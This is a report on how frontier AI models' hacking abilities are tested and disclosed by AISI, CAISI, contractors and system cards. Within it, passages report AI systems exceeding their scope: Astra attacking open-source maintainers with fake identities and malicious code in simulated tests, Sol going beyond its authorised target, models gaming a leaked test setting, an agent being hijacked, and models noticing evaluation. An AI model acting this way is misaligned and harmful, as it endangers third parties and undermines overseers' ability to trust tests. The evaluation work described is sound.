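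The tester needs a checkpoint close to the one customers will get. Measuring hacking ability also requires the developer to switch off the safeguards, as OpenAI did for AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the model's reasoning. A tester who can read the full text can more easily tell a deliberate failure from a lack of skill, and can notice partial success. Irregular, for example, can give credit for a hidden app's name only if it can read the model's reasoning.

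Some outside assessors get much more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and question the staff responsible. They will study the models' alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend) and OpenAI's safeguards, not hacking ability, but the same access would help someone testing hacking ability. For instance, a tester could search the training data for a challenge's solution instead of inferring from scores whether the model had trained on it.

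Testers often have little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days. At the median of 15.4 hours per run, 12 consecutive runs would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at once. Four days also leaves little time to improve elicitation, since AISI's staff once spent two weeks on a scaffold alone.

The developer usually needs to see the findings before the public does, because they may include flaws that someone could exploit. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's experts had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could give an intruder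 control of the computer systems the agent was using. The experts were testing the security of a product rather than the hacking ability of a model, but they gave OpenAI specific faults to repair, which was more useful than a score.

Whether outside testers can publish their results depends on their agreement with the developer. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings. Other testers may be allowed to publish only after the developer has fixed a flaw, or may have to keep their results confidential.

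### AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works closely with the NCSC, which helps British organisations defend their systems. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

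The NCSC's experts reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI. This supports AISI's claim that the range had no planted route. It is weaker evidence that the network was secure, because AISI's own review missed the router mistake and two models then got through.

The NCSC also bases advice on AISI's results. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. He advised them to take systems off the internet where possible and to patch vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, Help Net Security reports. AISI's results came too late to influence the release, but defenders can still act on this advice.

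| Model | AISI's tests | Release | AISI's public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | April 2026, to selected organisations | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | By the end of April 2026 | April 2026, to paying customers | End of April 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10–13 November 2026 | Mid-November 2026, to paying customers | 1 December 2026 |

AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after that model's release. The same report included AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, nearly three months after OpenAI began releasing it.

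A two-week delay is reasonable if AISI uses it to review transcripts and check the results. The delay matters less to outsiders when access to the model is restricted. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview while only selected organisations had the model, so other defenders could read them before most attackers could try it. Customers of GPT-6.2 Astra had no such chance to read the results before the model was widely available.

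### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* in The Decoder.

The centre used to publish some of its work. In December 2024, under an earlier name, it published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 with AISI. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included hacking tasks. Other testers could use its study of cheating on Cybench and CVE-Bench to correct their own methods.

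By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still was not publishing research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI.

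Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone has softened the results if they are not published.

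The centre has continued to write guidance, and on 16 October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instruction. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing models. They are useful to anyone who runs hacking tests, especially after the summer's break-ins, but they do not show how well any particular model can hack.

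### The voluntary hacking tests of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up another kind of test, a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave them 60 days to develop this process and design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models.

The procedure has several steps:

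1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access.

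The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn the government's conclusion without learning exactly how officials reached it.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the shorter period of "up to 30 days" would let laboratories comply without delaying releases, because they could run the review alongside their other preparations (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). Thirty days would be far longer than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is only the maximum, so the government may get much less.

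Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to models with a meaningful step up in hacking ability, not to "incremental version numbers". Version numbers are a poor guide to how much hacking ability has improved. GPT-6.2 Astra looks like an incremental update, yet it solved Zero Energy in about 36% of the time its predecessor took. The order's threshold is a better rule because it depends on ability, provided the government tests enough updates to find those that exceed it.

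The quality of the classified tests is also uncertain. Shortly before the deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were outpacing existing benchmarks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's business is testing AI systems, so Slater has a commercial reason to dismiss free benchmarks, but the saturation of Cybench and OpenAI's internal challenges supports his point. Classified tests can stay out of training data, but they can also become saturated, and outsiders would not know when that happened.

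On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that an official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing the next steps. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

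Keeping the challenges secret protects them from contamination, but this is a much weaker reason to keep the rest of the framework secret. Without revealing any challenges, the government could explain how long tests last, whether safeguards are off and what happens after a model crosses the threshold. Until it does, readers can learn very little about a model from a company's statement that it took part in the tests.

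### Contractors who test for their clients

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory that hires a contractor gets specialists and private challenges without building everything itself, and the contractor gets early access to the laboratory's models. However, the contractor has a conflict of interest because it works for the company whose product it assesses.

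A contractor that displeases a client could lose future work, and only a few companies make frontier models. But it is unclear which result a client would prefer, since a low score makes a release easier to justify, while a high one may help sell the model to security teams. The contractor also has a reputation to protect, because its assessment is of little use if nobody believes it.

The bigger risk may come from decisions the client makes before the test begins. The client chooses which checkpoint to provide, when to provide it and perhaps which questions to ask, so an honest contractor could report accurate results from a test that was too narrow or too short. Contractors can also share responsibility for faults in a test, as Irregular did when its misunderstanding with Anthropic left models connected to the internet. An investigation of that mistake by the two companies is less independent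 than one by someone who had no part in it.

In July 2025 Irregular published a full report under its own name on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covering tests that ranged from single capture-the-flag challenges to simulated networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) summarises the report. Opus had become better at changing its approach when an attack failed and at attacks with many steps, but it still struggled to keep to a long plan after an unexpected obstacle. Because Irregular published its own report, readers can compare its account with that of its client, Anthropic.

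Irregular has since published its methods for FrontierCyber and separate assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These include findings that could embarrass a client, such as zero-days that Sol discovered in widely used products, and others that make the models look less dangerous, such as their weakness at evasion. This is some evidence that Irregular doesn't report only what its clients would like. But readers can't tell what Irregular left out, and nobody outside the company can rerun its private challenges.

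AISI's tests provide a useful check because AISI doesn't sell its services to the developers. AISI and Irregular used different tasks, and both found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol. This makes it less likely that the result came from a commercial interest. But AISI is not completely independent of the companies either, since a developer could refuse it access to the next model.

### Models that anyone can download

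Outsiders often test open-weight models only after release, when they can download the weights without asking permission. In July 2026, AISI planned to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once the developer had published the weights. Earlier access requires an agreement with the developer. The Decoder lists five companies that have such an agreement with CAISI, and none of them made the open models in AISI's comparison.

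With an open model, a tester can avoid sending private challenges to the developer's computers. AISI did not use the developers' services for the open models it tested, but it did not say why.

AISI estimated how far open models trail closed ones by finding older closed models with similar results and counting the months between release dates. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of about four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which gives a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

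The estimate of 4 to 7 months is rough. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model of its time. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

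The lag describes how long open models took to match closed models released before April 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December, Haigh used a lag of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag gives January to March 2027, and a seven-month lag gives April. Defenders would be wise to plan for those dates, but the forecast assumes that open developers can keep pace after a much larger jump.

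The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if there is a step it can never get past.

Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI asked again. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing, and the developer can't monitor private copies or ban their users. A test without safeguards therefore gives a fairly close measure of what the public can get from an open model.

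Open models most need early testing because nobody can recall every copy after a worrying result, yet outsiders often test them late. Defenders can still learn from a late test how much time they have before other attackers catch up.

### Who can delay a release

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. It can warn the developer, which may then delay the release, and it can warn the public.

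The American tests are voluntary too. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The October guidance on incidents recommends outside auditors and a risk assessment before a training run, test or deployment. But the organisation's leadership still decides whether to start or resume, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

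The government can still pressure companies in other ways. The Decoder points to the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as evidence that cooperation may be less voluntary than it looks. Such pressure might delay a release, but it depends on who is in office and what they want, so it can't replace a rule that applies equally to every company.

*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. OpenAI had already called for mandatory tests by CAISI before the most powerful models are released. It argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make such decisions.

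The Decoder also suspects a commercial motive. Large companies can afford a government review more easily than small ones, and mandatory tests could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. These concerns are a reason to set the threshold by ability and keep the process affordable, but not a strong reason to leave testing voluntary, because a company that expects to fail has the most to gain from declining a voluntary test. Mandatory testing would still need a competent tester, and CAISI would have serious difficulty filling that role with its current budget and vacant leadership.

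The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (one on the scale of the whole EU). It can request access through the model's programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

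The AI Act does not, however, require the Commission's approval before a release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, which may happen before launch, but it doesn't have to delay the release for a hacking test. An investigation takes time, so the Commission is more likely to restrict a model that is already released than to delay its launch. If the model is open-weight, copies that people have already downloaded would remain in use even if the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw it.

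## What system cards disclose and what they leave out

Most people learn how well a new model can hack from its system card, since only the developer and a few testers can use the model before release. Shortly before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised that the card would give more details of its safety, security and alignment tests, and it published the card with the model on 3 September 2026. The cyber section covers six automated tests, attacks supervised by OpenAI's experts, and results from Irregular. It still leaves out several test settings that readers need to interpret the scores.

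### A checklist for the cyber part of a card

The questions below apply to any developer's system card. The answers are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and are based on its text, not on values estimated from its charts.

| Question | Astra's card | Deciding words or details |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks are there, and where do they come from? | Partly stated | Given for five of the six automated tests, but not for the recent V8 flaws |
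| How many runs did the model get per task? | Partly stated | "five different model attempts" on ExploitBench; four trials on SRE-Bench |
| What counted as success? | Partly stated | Clear for five tests; for the recent V8 flaws, only that the result is a rate of code execution |
| What was the token budget? | Partly stated | "a cap on the maximum tokens" on ExploitGym, without the figure |
| Which tools and information did the model have? | Partly stated | A full list for ExploitBench, much less for SEC-Bench Pro |
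| Which checkpoint took the test? | Partly stated | Older models "may reflect later versions"; nothing on which Astra checkpoint took the cyber tests |
| Were the safeguards on? | Partly stated | "without cyber safeguards" for the honeypot test |
| How often did the model refuse? | Absent | No count for the tests of hacking ability |
| How did people do on the same tasks? | Absent | No human baseline for any cyber test |
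| Did anyone check for cheating? | Partly stated | A judge checks each exploit on ExploitGym, but there is no cheating rate |
| What score would cross the threshold? | Absent | The threshold is a written description |
| What did outside testers find? | Stated | Irregular's results on three suites |
| Which tests has the developer dropped? | Stated | Two "because these evaluations have become saturated", and a third |

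Some of these gaps are easy to fill from other sources. At launch, OpenAI said it had measured the highest cyber scores without the public product's safeguards. The card gives separate figures for what customers get. With the standard safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders.

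The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. The key points in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* include both the perfect score on ExploitBench and the fact that exploit creation was blocked for now. Readers need to know about the safeguards to understand how both can be true.

The missing count of refusals is harder to work around, because a refused task gets the same score as a failed one. A model can still refuse tasks when the classifiers around it are switched off, since it learned to refuse in training.

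OpenAI addressed this problem in the biology part of the same card. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. OpenAI also tested for the most dangerous biological abilities with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which refuses far less. The cyber part mentions neither method.

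The biology part has human baselines too. On a virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and 12 scientists with doctorates took another of the tests. A comparable baseline for exploits would be expensive, because one task can take an expert days. OpenAI could count refusals with little effort, since it already has the records of the runs.

### Working back from the published scores

Readers can work out some of the missing settings with arithmetic. The calculations below use the scores and task counts that OpenAI published for Astra and assume that a model got the same number of runs on every task in a test.

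**ExploitBench.** OpenAI's description makes clear that Astra's 100% means the model ran its own code in at least one of five attempts on each of the 41 flaws. OpenAI adds that Astra did this even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested (reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks). The score doesn't show how reliable Astra was, because a model that succeeded only once in five attempts on every flaw would get the same 100% as one that never failed.

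GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% is harder to interpret because models that would be very different for a defender could get the same score. The test has 16 steps for each of 41 flaws, or 656 in total, and 78.5% corresponds to 515 of them. Sol could have fully exploited 32 flaws and made almost no progress on the rest, or it could have completed 12 or 13 steps on each flaw without fully exploiting any.

The set of recent V8 flaws contained 20, but the card's text doesn't give this number or the number of attempts. An appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September gives Astra's success rate as 31.5%. With 20 flaws, that rate requires at least ten attempts per flaw, or 200 in all. Out of 200 attempts, 63 successes would give 31.5%, and 78 would give the 39.0% that OpenAI published at launch. This supports reading both figures as the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Readers still can't tell whether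 Astra's successes were spread across the flaws or came mostly from a few easy ones.

**SEC-Bench Pro.** Astra's score of 85.4% is probably an average over repeated runs, which makes it more trustworthy than the card's text suggests. A single run at each of the 183 flaws can't produce that score, because 156 successes would give 85.2% and 157 would give 85.8%. Two runs per flaw can't produce it either, but three can, with 469 successes in 549 attempts. Three runs per flaw also fit Sol's 79.1%.

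Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks. Solving 368 of them would give 42.3% and solving 369 would give 42.5%, so OpenAI either averaged several runs or left some tasks out. OpenAI does state that partial progress on a task earns no credit.

The largest omission in OpenAI's description of the test is how many tokens the model could use, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the test from the description alone. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the card why the version of ExploitGym it used has 869 tasks, when the original had 898.

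**SRE-Bench.** OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.2% on this reverse-engineering test when given four attempts. This must be the share of tasks that Astra solved at least once, or 260 of 262. OpenAI's description, "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean the best score from four passes through the whole test. However, Astra averaged 88.0% on the first attempt, and with 262 tasks, chance would usually move the score of one pass by only about two percentage points, so the best of four passes would be very unlikely to reach 99.2%.

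The 262 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, because they come from only 19 programs. The test's builders compiled and protected each program in different ways, making about 14 versions of each on average. A model that understands one version will find the others easier. The card's text doesn't identify the two tasks Astra failed. If both came from the same program, Astra may have one specific weakness.

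Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, but its success rate varied by type of target. It broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 parsers (programs that read files in a particular format) and one of three proxies (programs that control what leaves a network). The text doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge. Solving 10 challenges with one attempt at each would be a much stronger result than solving each at least once in many attempts.

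OpenAI discloses less about the attacks its experts supervised than about any of the automated tests, although those attacks were the most important evidence for the Critical rating. It reports that the experts supervised "several" long evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but it gives results for only those two. Readers can't tell whether there were other targets, how many there were, or whether Astra failed at them.

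One of the two ways to reach Critical is to develop exploits for "many" systems. The number of targets tested therefore matters, because two successes on two targets would be stronger evidence than two successes on ten.

It is also unclear how much effort each success took. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on the browser and could direct up to 64 other agents. If all of them worked the whole time, the total would be more than 1,800 agent-hours, but the real figure may be a small fraction of this. The card's text gives no token count or cost. OpenAI withheld the product names because people may still be using unpatched versions, but it could have published the number of targets and the cost without helping an attacker.

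### Dropped tests

OpenAI has retired its internal CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, which are both saturated, and a third test, VulnLMP. The system card has no Astra score on any of them.

OpenAI had little reason to keep rating new models with saturated tests. But without a final score, readers have to trust OpenAI that the tests were saturated, and they can't connect the old results to those from the replacement tests. They therefore can't tell from OpenAI's cards how much better Astra is than the models of 2025 on a common measure. For VulnLMP, OpenAI's only explanation is that it now prefers its new automated tests and expert assessments.

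OpenAI did run the new tests on GPT-5.6 Sol as well, so Astra can be compared with the previous generation. SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench and the set of recent V8 flaws are new in the Astra card, so their results go back only one generation. ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro were already in Sol's card, but Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, so a later model can't score higher on it.

The card's biology part again sets a better example. OpenAI retired two tests there too, but it reported their results "a final time" and explained what was wrong with them. In one, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". Other laboratories can check their own tests for the same mistake. If OpenAI found similar faults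 in its retired cyber tests, publishing them would be just as useful.

Developers can also leave out a test for only some of the models in a family. The September appendix covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It has sections for five of the six automated tests but no section for SRE-Bench. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, below Critical, and described GPT-6 Sol as comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, "without a clear improvement in capabilities".

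That summary is fair, but the results behind it are mixed. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor on ExploitBench (81.7% against 78.5%) but lower on ExploitGym (22.1% against 30.3%) and SEC-Bench Pro (66.3% against 79.1%). OpenAI explains that the older model reached its best scores on the last two by using more tokens. SRE-Bench would have helped settle the comparison, because its programs are private and neither model could have seen them in training.

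### Scores that change between documents

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models "may vary from the values published at launch". Several results differ, both between documents and within the card.

| Result | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench | 7 of 11 attacks | 6 of 10 |
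| GPT-5.6 Sol attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get around a blocked command | 5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on the recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 31.5% |

The first two of the earlier figures come from Irregular's report on Sol, and the later ones come from the Astra card. FrontierCyber grew by 29 challenges in between. Sol solved 15 more challenges than before, so the new challenges alone could explain its higher score.

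In the card, where both models faced the same 226 challenges, the share Astra solved is about 2.5 times Sol's. The ratio rises to about four (38.1% against 9.6%) if Sol's score is taken from Irregular's earlier report instead. Both scores in a comparison should come from the same document, preferably the most recent one.

Changes in scoring have the same effect. For the Astra card, OpenAI slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench and updated the systems that run it, which raised scores a little overall. On SEC-Bench Pro, it chose to keep the May 2026 version it had used for Sol, although a newer version includes tasks on Linux. But it replaced the grading method because the old one sometimes misjudged the cause of a crash. A reader who compares Astra's score with the one in Sol's original card would therefore mistake a difference that is partly due to grading for a difference in ability.

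OpenAI revised the honeypot test and several other tests of behaviour after launch and published new scores in the September appendix. The main part of the card has a note about the change but still gives the original figures. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement gave another figure, that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. If this refers to the honeypot test, OpenAI has published three different rates for the same behaviour in Sol. Astra's rate was zero each time, so it was lower than Sol's on every figure, but Sol's exact rate is uncertain.

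The change in Astra's own score on the recent V8 flaws, from 39% at launch to 31.5% later, is more puzzling. If each figure comes from 200 attempts, chance would produce a gap this large at most about 12% of the time. OpenAI may have changed the test, the scaffold or the model's settings, but the appendix doesn't explain the difference. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 53.5%, so its apparent improvement is 14.5 percentage points measured from the launch figure and 22 measured from the later one.

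### What a summary loses

A finding can pass through several summaries before it reaches the public. The tester writes a report, and the developer summarises it in the system card, then condenses the card for the launch announcement. Each version can be accurate and still leave out something that would change a reader's conclusion.

For the Astra card, AISI tested whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything that Astra's tools returned, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked the suppliers of open-source software. Its methods included using fake identities and making harmless contributions to win a developer's trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI stated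 more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra carried out such attacks in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

OpenAI reports these numbers in the card along with AISI's caveats. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves outside tests. But AISI also pointed out that other developers' models had attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated. A summary with only the first caveat would make the finding look less serious than AISI considered it.

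Some percentages in the card are hard to interpret because they have no stated denominator. AISI found that Astra "often (81%)" tried to ask the user for permission and "sometimes (27%)" went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The 27% can't be the share of all runs that ended in an attack, since that was at most 12%.

OpenAI's shorter accounts leave out the finding. According to Socket, the launch announcement contrasted Sol's 48% with Astra's 0% but omitted the independent results. OpenAI's safety overview, published the same day, describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but doesn't mention AISI or any other outside tester.

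All of this is true. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's own tests, and the overview links to the full card. But a reader who sees only the 0% figure wouldn't expect that, in another tester's simulation, the model attacked outsiders in about one run in eight when the rules didn't mention the internet.

The card's account of Irregular's work has a smaller omission. OpenAI gives Sol's results next to Astra's for FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, but only Astra's for the 22 single challenges. Readers of the card therefore can't see that Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection. They also can't see Astra's gains in the other two areas, so OpenAI probably didn't leave out Sol's results to make Astra look stronger or weaker.

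OpenAI kept Apollo Research's caveats when it summarised Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage. According to the system card, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The card includes Apollo's view that, for these reasons, low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The paragraphs on Irregular don't specify how long testing lasted, which checkpoint was used or the token budget.

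The full account of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber tests came after its system card. The blogger thezvi writes that the card included outside tests by AISI and Irregular, and that AISI placed the model at the frontier. Two weeks later, AISI published its own account of the Zero Energy tests, which included the router mistake that gave the models extra access. Even then, news coverage could omit the caveat. Engadget wrote that the model "broke in on the first try", whereas Mathur opened his article with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it.

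The best source for any outside result is therefore the tester's own report, followed by the card and then the announcement. If the tester hasn't published a report, the most useful part of the card is its limitations paragraph. The limitations given for AISI's testing in the Astra card are frank. They include too little time to analyze more deeply how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and no completed tests of this with the model working as an agent.

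### Corrections after release

A system card can change after people have quoted it. The Astra card's change log gained six entries in its first month, on 9, 22 and 29 September. Some entries changed existing material, and others added new material, such as the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another on "dots". Dots is a product built on Astra that works continuously for a user.

The clearest correction concerns HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI had configured the test wrongly and replaced Astra's scores 19 days after launch. It announced the change in the log and above the affected table. But it didn't print the old scores beside the new ones, so readers need an archived copy to tell how large the error was.

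On 9 September OpenAI rewrote its section on metagaming, a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. To "reduce confusion", it removed a chart comparing measurements, and it added examples of the model's reasoning. The examples probably help, but anyone checking an argument based on the old chart now has to find the chart elsewhere. The same day, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations of its behaviour tests and explained which tests it had built after training Astra.

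No entry in the log describes a correction to the cyber scores. The 31.5% score on the recent V8 flaws appeared in the new appendix, with no note in the log that it differs from the figure published at launch.

Corrections to a card also don't automatically reach its summaries. The card opens with a list of seven safety findings, and the separate OpenAI overview has a nearly identical list. The card's paragraph on Astra's behaviour includes a sentence on how evaluation awareness limits the results, which is missing from the overview's version.

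thezvi noticed that on launch day OpenAI edited the GPT-6.2 system card's section on AI systems that improve AI. In his paraphrase, the text went from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He considered the two close enough, but anyone quoting the first version would attribute a firmer prediction to OpenAI than the card now contains.

Anyone who cites a system card should give the date they read it and keep a copy. Developers could make this less necessary by keeping every version online and listing the old score, the new score and the reason for each change.

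## Why the public sees only part of the results

OpenAI had good reason to leave some product names out of the GPT-6 Astra system card, because those products had unpatched flaws. It also left out the token budget for ExploitGym, which the unpatched flaws don't justify.

Companies and institutes have several reasons for secrecy, and each may justify withholding the score, the settings (such as the number of runs, the token budget and the checkpoint) or the content of the tasks, including the flaws and the attacks. The safety reasons mostly justify withholding the content.

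| Reason | Score | Settings | Task content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping tasks out of training data | No | No | Yes, while the suite is in use |
| Not publishing attack methods | No | Only the code of an unusually effective scaffold | Yes |
| Waiting for a patch | No | No | Yes, until users have the patch |
| Agreement with an outside tester | Depends on what it protects | Depends on what it protects | Depends on what it protects |
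| National security | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| Commercial interest | Weak reason | Sometimes, for a scaffold | Sometimes, if a contractor sells the test |

### Training data and attack methods

The risk of contamination justifies withholding the tasks, the flags and the full transcripts, which contain the solutions. But publishing the number of attempts a model had at a challenge wouldn't help later models solve it.

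The concern about attack methods is that a detailed account of a hard task could teach someone to carry out the attack. AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "to prevent misuse", but it evidently saw no danger in publishing the number of runs per task, which appears in the same paragraph.

Deciding whether to publish a scaffold is harder, because one that greatly improves a model's hacking could help an attacker. A tester can withhold the scaffold's code and still list the tools the model had.

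Costs are useful to readers too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. A reader who saw only the $50 figure would badly underestimate the cost of such a search.

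### Waiting for patches

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Carlini and colleagues therefore described some of the vulnerabilities without naming the software, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Anthropic's existing benchmarks. Partly for that reason, and partly to avoid contamination, Anthropic had the model search for unknown security flaws, which are dangerous to publish until someone repairs them.

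As a partial solution, Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of the flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text has not changed. Anthropic promised to release each document when disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after it reported the flaw.

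A hash proves that Anthropic already had the document in April. Until the document is public, outsiders can't check whether the flaw is real or serious. They also can't tell from the hash how many searches found nothing.

Outsiders had to trust Anthropic's totals as well. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends the reports that look most severe to human reviewers, so the 198 may not be typical. A random sample would have supported the estimate better, and Anthropic could have published the result without revealing any vulnerabilities.

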